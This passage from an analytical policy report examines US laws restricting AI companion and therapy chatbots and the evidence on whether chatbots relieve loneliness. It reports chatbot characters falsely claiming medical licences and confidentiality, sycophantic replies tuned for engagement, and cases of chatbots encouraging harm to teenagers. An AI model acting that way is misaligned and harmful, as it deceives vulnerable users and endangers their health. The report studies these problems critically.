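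- A July bill from Husted and Senator Andy Kim would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

The House of Representatives passed a broader package on children's online safety by a large majority on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that the Senate had different versions of some of the package's measures. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, including measures on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

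None of these proposals had become law when Hochul signed New York's bill, so for now a teenager's protection depends on the state she lives in. Any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The case for restriction

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, argues for New York's approach in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet on an earlier draft of the law. The group argues that chatbots' constant availability, validation and mirroring of emotions speed up attachment, which can displace real relationships. It says general-purpose chatbots need the same rules because a child who moves from homework to personal problems tends to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

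If emotional use often starts this way, as Shi and colleagues also think, restricting features could keep some teenagers from becoming attached.

Common Sense Media also cites a survey in which one in three teenagers found conversations with AI companions as satisfying as those with real friends. This could mean that chatbots are displacing friends, or that the teenagers' friendships were already poor.

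New York's attorney general, Letitia James, whose office helped write the bill, says there is "overwhelming evidence" that too many children encounter inappropriate and dangerous content on chatbots. Teenagers' accounts of sexual roleplay support her, and forbidding it can be justified without a theory about loneliness. But New York's law restricts expressions of sympathy as well as dangerous content, and the evidence that occasional sympathy harms a child is much weaker than the evidence about dangerous content.

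Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) presents the most developed argument, law professor Gaia Bernstein's proposal to regulate companion chatbots as a public health matter. Companies would have to show that a product is safe before selling it, as drug makers do. Because many companion chatbots are already on the market, the most urgent tool would be a recall, which removes a product until its maker has fixed it. Bernstein argues that many so-called bans work as recalls, since they apply to chatbots that simulate companionship and not to all AI.

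The proposal's best point is that a rule for every company removes a competitive reason not to build safer chatbots. Without one, a company that makes its chatbot less captivating risks losing users to one that doesn't, which discourages even executives who want a safer product. The proposal also partly addresses the complaint about lost support, because a recalled product can return in a safer form.

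The comparison with drugs and cars is helpful but imperfect, because the warmth that worries regulators is often what users like about a companion, whereas a faulty brake is no part of a car's appeal. A regulator would also have to decide what "safe" means. A month-long trial like Kirk and colleagues' could detect early signs of dependence before a launch, but harm to children's social skills might take years to appear, and companies update their models far more often than that. The proposal would work best for failures that testers can find quickly, such as sexual replies to a child or a character that discourages users from leaving.

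The supporters also have their own interests. Common Sense Media helped develop the New York bill and can claim it as a success. The bill gives James's office new powers. Hochul signed it during a re-election campaign, and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In California, penalties go to the office of the prosecutor who brings the case, or to a law enforcement fund if the attorney general brings it. None of this makes the supporters' arguments wrong, but politicians benefit more from passing a child-safety law than from checking later whether it worked.

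### What the opponents say

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, argues that bans would deprive young people of support available at any hour. It says they use companion chatbots to practise social skills, explore their personalities and seek help with their feelings. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study that gives some idea of how many could be affected. It found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

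That figure includes young people who sought support but didn't benefit from it. ITIF itself says that most young people see AI companions as a tool rather than a friend. If so, most of them would lose little under New York's law, which lets a chatbot answer a question about panic attacks as long as it doesn't pretend to care. The argument is much stronger against the GUARD Act, or against a company that responds to the state laws by excluding minors.

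ITIF also objects that lawmakers apply rules meant for companion chatbots to general-purpose ones. That fairly describes New York's law, which will impose costs on companies whose products mostly help with homework. But most adults who use AI socially seem to do so on general-purpose chatbots, and Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. Exempting these products would make the law easier to follow but much less relevant to the problem.

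A later report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), advises lawmakers against age checks for everyone, legally required time limits and bans for all minors. It recommends parental controls, more research and an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device. California's age signal is similar but not optional, and parents can change the law's time limits, so California's law is closer to ITIF's position than New York's is.

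Relying on parents helps least when a child has nobody paying attention. A 15-year-old whose parents would link an account, read the alerts and adjust the settings may already have someone to talk to. California partly allows for this by keeping the strictest settings for children without a linked parent, but those settings cannot replace an attentive adult.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, opposed New York's bill in a letter to the legislature. CCIA (2026) objected that terms such as "flattery" and "matters personal to the user" were too vague for companies to know in advance whether they were complying. It predicted that companies would abandon adaptive tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils.

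Its members would bear the cost of the law, but the complaint about vagueness has merit, and Gluck, who does not speak for the industry, raises a similar concern. The restriction on flattery became broader after the letter. The draft covered flattery that a chatbot put ahead of a user's safety, whereas the final law covers flattery in general. A tutoring chatbot that calls a mediocre essay brilliant is presumably flattering the pupil, but praise for a good essay should be allowed. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify such cases, but companies may redesign their products out of caution before those rules arrive.

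CCIA also proposed protecting only children under 13, which would suit the industry but do little for teenagers, the age group that prompted the law. That limit would have excluded Raine, who was 16, and Sewell Setzer, who was 14, as well as nearly all the teenagers in the research on Character.AI.

Researchers who study young people's chatbot use have different concerns, mainly that teenagers could suddenly lose a companion or the characters they use for stories. These researchers have no product to sell, though Namvarpour and colleagues promote their own design framework. Their evidence comes from people who post about chatbots, so it is better for identifying who could be hurt than for estimating how many.

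Not all young people's organisations oppose restriction. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance supported the New York bill and said young people did not want their friends "to be sucked into addictive chatbots". His view fits Pew's finding that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people.

Neither side has solved the problem of age assurance. Teenagers can pass as adults if the check is weak, but a strict check requires everyone to provide a face scan or document before they can confide in a chatbot. People who value their anonymity may leave or accept the child's version. New York's requirement that companies delete the information immediately should reduce the risk of a leak, but users can't easily confirm that a company has done so.

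### What Australia's social media ban can show

CCIA predicted, without giving data, that New York's law would push minors towards foreign or underground companion apps. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, is a rough comparison. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

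Companies can evidently enforce an age limit on a large scale when a government requires it. But the figure is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or inactive. The figure also leaves out children the checks missed and those who opened new accounts with a false age.

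The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, said downloads of alternative apps had jumped when the ban began, but use of them had not. If that pattern lasted, fewer children switched than UNICEF had feared. But a month is too short to be sure, and children who stayed on the same platforms under a false age did not need an alternative.

Switching is probably easier with chatbots than with social networks. A teenager who moves alone to an unfamiliar social network has good reason to give up on it because her friends aren't there, but she can enjoy talking to a new chatbot immediately without them. It won't be the same companion, which matters a great deal to some users, but it may be good enough for someone who just wants a sympathetic reply at midnight. Australia's experience may therefore be too reassuring a guide to what New York can expect.

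### An illustration with invented numbers

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** They illustrate how the result of a ban depends on what people do next and are not estimates of what any law will achieve.

Suppose a ban takes a companion chatbot away from 100 teenagers. Some find people to spend time with, and each end up 3 points better off than if they had kept the chatbot. Others switch to a less safe product and each end up 2 points worse off. The rest go without, and each lose a point if the chatbot was helping them, gain a point if it was harming them, and see no change if it did neither.

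Suppose F teenagers find people, S switch, and W go without. If each teenager who goes without changes by g points, the total effect is 3F − 2S + gW points.

| Find people / switch / go without | Chatbot had helped (g = −1) | No difference (g = 0) | Chatbot had harmed (g = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 60 / 35 | −140 | −105 | −70 |
| 15 / 35 / 50 | −75 | −25 | +25 |
| 15 / 15 / 70 | −55 | +15 | +85 |
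| 30 / 35 / 35 | −15 | +20 | +55 |

If going without leaves teenagers no better or worse off, the ban does net good when more than two find human company for every three who switch. If the chatbot had been harming those who go without, the ban can do net good even when nobody finds company, as long as fewer than a third of the whole group switch. If it had been helping them, more than a quarter of the group must find company for the ban to do net good, even when nobody switches, and that minimum rises as more teenagers switch.

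These thresholds explain much of the disagreement. Defenders of restriction tend to assume that the chatbot was harmful and that few users will switch, which puts them towards the bottom right of the table. Opponents assume that it was helpful and that many will switch, which puts them near the top left. Both sides can calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions. No available study of Character.AI's ban shows which row is most accurate.

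The table leaves out teenagers who would have started using the chatbot later. If the ban keeps another 50 from starting and each is half a point better off, that adds 25 points, which cancels the loss in the middle column of the second row. A ban can therefore be bad for existing users and still be worthwhile over several years. This is an argument for treating existing and would-be users differently, as Luka did with Replika.

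Averages can also hide a rare catastrophe. If a chatbot would have encouraged one of the 100 teenagers to die by suicide, preventing that would matter more than all the other effects in the table. But if that teenager switched to a less safe product, the ban could make the death more likely.

Human support would also change the result, even under the same ban. In the second row, the total is −25 when going without makes no difference. If ten of the 50 teenagers who go without found people to support them instead, the total would rise to +5.

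### Do the laws provide human help?

Neither law funds counselling, youth clubs or other sources of companionship, or requires companies to offer them. New York's law forbids chatbots to discourage minors from seeking help from professionals or suitable adults, but it doesn't require chatbots to suggest seeking that help. California's law has a similar prohibition and lets chatbots give children information about bullying, abuse and neglect.

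California does require a way to reach a human in an emergency. A crisis line connects a child to a trained person, and an alert may bring in a parent. These are valuable when a child is in immediate danger, but they offer much less to a 15-year-old whose classmates went on a trip without her, and who will still be lonely when her two hours are up.

A defender could reasonably answer that product-safety laws rarely pay for alternatives and lawmakers can fund mental health care separately. The New York branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness took roughly this position, supporting the chatbot bill while calling for robust youth mental health services. But lawmakers could have used the bill's penalties to provide some of that funding. New York's 2025 reminder law sends its penalties to a suicide prevention fund, while S9051B does not direct its penalties to that fund or to any other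 service for young people.

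## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's law covers people of any age but restricts only what companies offer as therapy, whereas New York's and California's new laws mostly concern teenagers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The legislature had passed it unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), the state department that licenses therapists and enforces the Act.

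### What the Act forbids

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means any service meant to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had mental health conditions, and public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy".

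Psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing and routine messages. They may also use it to keep notes, track progress in anonymised data and find referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get written consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count as consent.

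A licensed professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect a client's emotions, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't approved. The AI also may not communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a clinical or professional setting.

This last rule makes it illegal for a psychologist to give an anxious client a chatbot for bad nights between appointments, even if the psychologist reads the transcripts every morning. Oddly, if the client opens ChatGPT on the same night with no professional involved, the client breaks no law, and OpenAI probably doesn't either.

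Violations cost up to $10,000 each. The department sets the amount after a hearing, according to the circumstances and the degree of harm.

### Does it cover ChatGPT?

The Act doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots. Read broadly, it could cover ChatGPT when it talks someone through a panic attack, because that is a service that improves mental health. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT to the public as therapy, and the self-help exemption depends on what a product purports to be. A company would probably argue that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that never calls itself a therapist, and most commentators seem to agree. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) notes that wellness apps such as Calm, which offers guided meditation, remain legal.

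Chatbot characters are harder to classify. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a chatbot named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, with a disclaimer in smaller print that everything it says should be treated as fiction. The Daily Herald raised the question of whether a disclaimer would be enough to comply with the ban. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department, declined to discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

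If the narrow reading is right, the Act leaves most emotional use alone.

### One app left and another changed its description

The department relies on complaints to find violations. It publishes its enforcement actions monthly, and IDFPR's *April 2026 Enforcement Actions* (2026) includes an order to an unlicensed person to stop clinical practice. In the sixteen months since the Act took effect, no fine or order under it against a chatbot company seems to have become public. The department could have settled complaints quietly, or companies may have avoided them by leaving Illinois.

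Within days of the ban, Ash, an app that calls itself the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in Illinois from creating profiles, telling them that the state was still working out its policies. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that Ash later urged users to email their legislators, calling the law misguided because it shut out apps such as Ash but did nothing about the unregulated chatbots that had worried lawmakers.

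Earkick, whose chatbot is the cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois. In September 2025 the company changed its website's description of the panda from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called parts of the law "very muddy".

Changing a chatbot's label can still do some good, because a person with severe depression may be less likely to rely on a self-care panda than on an AI counsellor. But if the chatbot's replies stay the same, anyone who keeps talking to it faces the same risks.

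Other states have followed Illinois, though counts differ. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app maker's website, lists Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont as prohibiting AI therapy without a licensed professional. Rhode Island's law copies the structure of Illinois's almost word for word. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Colorado, Maine and Tennessee. Tennessee's law only stops companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional, so whether it counts as a ban depends on the definition. The governor of California vetoed the state's AI therapy bill.

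### Utah's alternative

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they follow rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, applies to generative chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It covers them only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition.

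The "reasonable person" test could extend Utah's law to products that Illinois's Act does not cover. Users could reasonably believe that ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety even if OpenAI does not market it as a therapist.

A chatbot supplier in Utah may not sell users' messages or health information, or use what they type to choose which products to advertise to them. It must label any advertisements shown in a conversation and disclose any sponsorship. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, whenever someone returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

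The disclosure rule is probably the least useful. Plain notices had no measurable effect in the chatbot experiments, and people who choose an AI mental health app already know they are using AI. The privacy rules are more useful, because someone who describes a trauma to an app can't easily find out where the record goes.

Utah also gives companies a reason to build safer products. A company can defend itself against a claim of unlicensed practice if it has written a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must explain how the company involves licensed therapists, responds to acute danger and puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

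That is a demanding standard, but the law doesn't require the state to approve the policy or check the tests before people start using the chatbot. A weak policy might be discovered only after someone has been hurt. Illinois avoids that risk by allowing no AI therapy at all, so even a company with good evidence has no way to present it.

### The treatment gap

The case against Illinois's approach depends heavily on the treatment gap, the share of people who need mental health care and do not get it. In the US government's 2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 23% of adults had had a mental illness in the past year, and about half of them had received no treatment. If Illinois's roughly ten million adults resemble the rest of the country, more than a million of them had a mental illness and went untreated that year.

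Some of them didn't want treatment, and some would have recovered without it. Others looked for a therapist but couldn't find or afford one. In 2024 the federal health workforce agency estimated that about 122 million Americans lived in areas with too few mental health professionals. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that high costs and uneven access for insured patients add to the shortage. Some insured people may find that no nearby therapist who accepts their insurance has an appointment.

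Wright thinks chatbots could help people before they reach a crisis if companies base them on science, involve experts and have humans monitor them. But she added, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently."

### How many people use chatbots because they cannot get care?

Ibarra reports an estimate that one in eight teenagers and young adults use chatbots for mental health help or advice. RAND's figure is higher, at 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21. Neither figure shows how many of these users had tried to get professional help.

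*Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (Rousmaniere et al., 2025) surveyed 499 American adults with ongoing mental health conditions who had used a language model. Almost half had used one for psychological support. Of that group, about 90% gave accessibility as a reason and 70% gave affordability.

So cost matters to many of these users. But "accessible" can mean that a chatbot answers at 3 a.m., which few therapists would do even in a state with plenty of them. Someone who pays for weekly therapy can also find a chatbot affordable. The survey doesn't show what share of users would otherwise have seen a human therapist. It also sampled only people who already used language models, so it can't show how common such use is among everyone with a mental illness.

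It would be better to ask what people did immediately before they turned to the chatbot, because someone who called six therapists and joined three waiting lists has a much stronger complaint against Illinois's law than someone who never wanted a therapist.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can treat mental illness comes from a trial of Therabot. A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot for this purpose and trained it on therapy vignettes and transcripts that the team wrote. Heinz and colleagues (2025) published the results in *NEJM AI* as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Shastri describes it as the first known randomised trial of a generative chatbot for mental health treatment.

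The researchers recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Four weeks later, the total falls had reached 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about weight and body image also improved more with Therabot.

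The difference in depression symptoms between Therabot users and people on the waiting list, about 3.5 points, is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect than the 51% average fall among users that news reports often cite. The 51% figure overstates the effect because people on the waiting list improved too.

Researchers often criticise comparisons with waiting lists because people on them know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help, which can make a treatment seem better than it is. But the comparison is quite apt for the argument about access, because someone who faces months without a therapist wants to know whether Therabot is better than waiting, and in this trial it was. The trial can't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, even though users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists.

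Staff also monitored every conversation. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four people assigned to use it. At the same rate, staff at a service with a million users would have to step in about 260,000 times within weeks. Many of those cases might be minor, but the trial tested Therabot with human supervision.

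The evidence for Ash is weaker. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull et al., 2025) followed 305 of its users for up to ten weeks and found that their depression and anxiety fell. The study had no comparison group. People often start using such an app when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway, as the people on Therabot's waiting list did.

### Why companion chatbots are different

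Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research on Therabot, says researchers need larger studies to learn whether it works for large numbers of people. Even if it does, that would be little evidence of whether Replika or a Character.AI psychologist works.

Therapists and commercial chatbots are trained differently. A therapist treating depression may ask a client to test a belief, face something frightening or see a friend despite not wanting to. Many commercial chatbots tend to agree with the user, and their makers want people to keep coming back. If a man tells a chatbot that all his colleagues despise him, sympathy may comfort him for the evening but strengthen the belief, whereas a chatbot that follows cognitive behavioural therapy would ask him what evidence he has.

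In the Therabot trial, researchers also recruited people with particular symptoms, read every exchange, and kept staff ready to intervene. No researchers do this for commercial companions, whose users may include people with psychosis or in immediate danger without the company knowing.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots did no more for people's emotional health than cold ones. The trial did not test therapy, so it doesn't contradict Therabot's results, but it does suggest that warmth alone wasn't what helped Therabot's users. That is another reason for caution, because warmth is much of what companion apps sell.

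Illinois's Act makes no exception for products backed by good evidence. It would prohibit a company from offering Therabot to the public in its current form, even if the next trial went very well. Jacobson complained that the state gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective.

In February 2026 an Illinois bill, HB 5003, proposed a narrow exemption from the state's ban on AI therapy for clinical research at academic medical centres. An ethics board would have to approve each study, and the AI could only supplement licensed professionals, who would be available to intervene. The telehealth trade group ATA Action supported the exemption in its *IL HB 5003 Comment Letter* (2026) but objected that it left out devices cleared by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the bill, patients could use a system while researchers studied it but lose access once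 the FDA had cleared it. ATA Action's members would profit from a wider exemption, but the objection is sound. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March, according to FastDemocracy's *AI-ASSISTED THERAPY RESEARCH* (2026).

### Does the ban push people to worse chatbots?

According to Ash's message to its users, the law removes tools built for mental health and leaves people with chatbots not designed for it. The first part is true of Ash itself, and the second is true if, as seems likely, the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

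No published data seem to show that people switched. Ash's developer would know how many users it had in Illinois, but not where they went. Popular Science's headline, *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, is a safer prediction. People were asking ChatGPT about their mental health before the Act and will no doubt continue, but that doesn't show that the Act led anyone to switch to ChatGPT.

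The people who switched are probably few compared with those who never used a specialised app. Most emotional use was already on general-purpose chatbots, so the Act can't have displaced or protected many people. Critics who call it a disaster for access and supporters who call it a major protection for patients both seem to overestimate its reach.

It is also unclear whether switching from a specialised app makes someone less safe. Earkick has a panic button for calling a trusted person, and it encourages users to find a therapist if their mental health gets worse. But Stephan said the app was never designed to prevent suicide, and nobody would call the police if a user told the panda about thoughts of self-harm. A general-purpose chatbot from a large company might handle that conversation better or worse, and only a direct comparison could show which.

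Researchers could test the claim fairly cheaply by surveying people in Illinois and in neighbouring states without a ban, asking which chatbots they used before and after August 2025 and whether they had seen a therapist. If use of ChatGPT for mental health rose faster in Illinois while use of specialised apps fell, that would support Ash's argument. An increase in visits to therapists would support the state's argument. Rhode Island and Vermont passed their bans in June 2026, so researchers could still survey people there while they remember what they did before the change.

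### The regulators' case

Supporters of the ban say that chatbots deceive people about what they are, give dangerous advice and are accountable to no one. The evidence of deception is strong. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), a reporter asked characters on five services, including Replika, about their credentials, and all five gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, complained to regulators about therapist characters that also falsely promised confidentiality.

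A false licence number is worse than an ordinary chatbot error because a patient would use the number to decide whether to trust the advice. But a state can forbid such claims without forbidding AI therapy. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its existing Medical Practice Act. The state's investigator had found a character that posed as a psychiatrist and offered to assess whether medication might help.

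Illinois state representative Bob Morgan, the bill's sponsor, said that unqualified chatbots were giving people "dangerous, non-clinical advice" when they most needed help. Therabot's record partly supports this worry, because even though clinicians trained the model, it sometimes needed correcting. Most commercial products have nobody monitoring them in real time. But the Act probably doesn't cover the chatbots that most people ask for advice.

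The argument about accountability is the hardest to answer. A therapist who harms a client can lose their licence, and Illinois's Act requires therapists to keep records and conversations confidential. Chatbots are not licensed, and the company that makes one may go out of business before it can compensate anyone. Conversations that people had with Character.AI's therapist characters may now be sold in the company's bankruptcy. Treto also argues that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". The first two can be tested, and Therabot's results make a flat denial that AI can replicate them less convincing. Ethical responsibility is different, because improving a chatbot's replies does not make anyone accountable for them.

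That reasoning supports requiring a responsible human, but it doesn't explain why the Act stops a licensed psychologist from taking that responsibility and supervising a chatbot between appointments. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists protecting the jobs of mental health providers among the law's aims, and the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers lobbied for it. The profession knows what can go wrong, but it also has an interest in keeping machines out.

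Kyle Hillman, the association's lobbyist, rejects the idea that a shortage of therapists justifies a substitute. He told Shastri that offering a bot instead to people with serious illness or suicidal thoughts is "such a privileged position". He has a point, since poorer patients could end up with software while richer ones keep their therapists. But he also said that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and some of those people might do well with a modest, carefully tested tool. The Act provides no such tool, nor any money or other measures to shorten the wait for people who do need a therapist.

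## Trials of what relieves loneliness

Illinois, New York and California restrict chatbots without providing anyone else to talk to. How much lonely people lose depends on how well chatbots relieve loneliness, and on whether human contact that a university or health service can arrange would relieve it better. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) have compared the two.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

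Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and three colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each student to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student they did not know, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry. The diary group showed how much loneliness would change anyway, through time or daily reflection.

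Sam, the chatbot, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the researchers instructed it to listen actively, validate feelings and act like a caring friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, so the amount of texting can't explain the results.

The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out or lacking companionship, before the two weeks began and again on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, the supportive chatbot, and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

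A fall of 9% is modest. A student who scored 40 on the questionnaire at the start would score about 36 at the end. But the students had no training and needed only a phone and a name.

Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than others were after writing in their diaries. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which makes its failure to reduce loneliness harder to explain. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel less alone. The message logs fit this idea, since students offered far more sympathy to one another than to Sam. But the researchers did not vary how much sympathy students could give, so they have not tested it.

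Another, plainer explanation is that a fellow student might become a friend. She can suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details when the trial ended. If that prospect accounted for most of the benefit, the researchers measured the value of meeting someone as much as the value of texting. A university deciding what to offer new students could reasonably ignore the distinction.

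Some details of the trial may have favoured the human partners. The pairs met briefly in person before texting. De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a research review, that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as Replika does. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. The last questionnaire came on day 15, so the trial does not show whether the benefit faded by the end of the semester or grew as friendships developed.

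Sam's users ended up no worse off than the diary writers, so the researchers warn against reading the result as proof that chatbots make people lonelier.

### Relief that wears off overnight

Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had online participants spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion chatbot, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 among those who chatted with the chatbot and from 38 to 31 among those who chatted with a person. It rose from 41 to 46 among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

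The same team then ran a week-long experiment. Each day, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness was about 6 points lower after a session than before it. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same size for the rest of the week.

Loneliness must have risen again between sessions, because seven of those drops would have added up to about 41 points, and the average score before a session was only 37. Scores drifted down over the week, but they also did in the comparison group. De Freitas accepts in the later review that the relief does not build up from one session to the next.

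The experiments that found relief and the trial that found none can both be right, because they measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a conversation, while the UBC team asked about loneliness at the end of two weeks. A pleasant chat can make someone feel better for a short while without making them less lonely two weeks later. Dunigan Folk, another member of the UBC team, compares chatbots to "social junk food". Whether a person is lonely over months depends largely on having people to see and count on, and talking to a chatbot every evening for a week doesn't give them any more such people.

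How well a chatbot appears to relieve loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. It seems effective compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but much less so compared with writing in a diary.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a conversation with a warm chatbot improved people's mood more than one with a cold chatbot, but the improvement shrank over the weeks.

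Brief relief can still be worth having. Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may need to get through the night more than they need a wider circle of friends. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. This figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but measuring average loneliness after two weeks would not detect such a benefit.

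### Longer trials of chatbots

Replika has done no better than Sam at relieving loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, there was no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

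Word games are a good comparison for Replika because they also involve typing alone on a phone for ten minutes. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations (a moderate effect) or larger. The researchers could have missed a small benefit or harm from Replika.

On days 7 and 14, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did (1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The gap had closed by day 21. Talking to a chatbot may increase people's desire for human company or remind them of what they lack.

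Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were no better than other participants'. They may have been expressing how much they liked Replika more than describing a change in their lives, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which users credit a companion with helping them.

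A study by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is much larger, with 981 participants, but all of them used ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and that participants also socialised slightly less. Without a group that didn't use chatbots, they can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change, and they note that holidays or the season might have.

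Heavier users still ended up lonelier after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Falling out with a friend partway through the study might well have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

The researchers did assign topics at random. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could discuss whatever they liked. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot reduces loneliness, although the difference was small and disappeared in a more detailed analysis.

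At least one longer trial favoured a chatbot. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students given nothing. Like the waiting list in the Therabot trial, a comparison with nothing can make a chatbot look more effective than it is, which is why the UBC team included a diary group. A chatbot built to support well-being also differs from one that a company has tuned for romance. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from Sam and Replika that every chatbot must fail.

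### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or chatbots to loneliness?

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials do, but their results make it hard to tell cause from effect. Loneliness and chatbot use could each lead to the other, or something else, such as a long illness, could lead to both.

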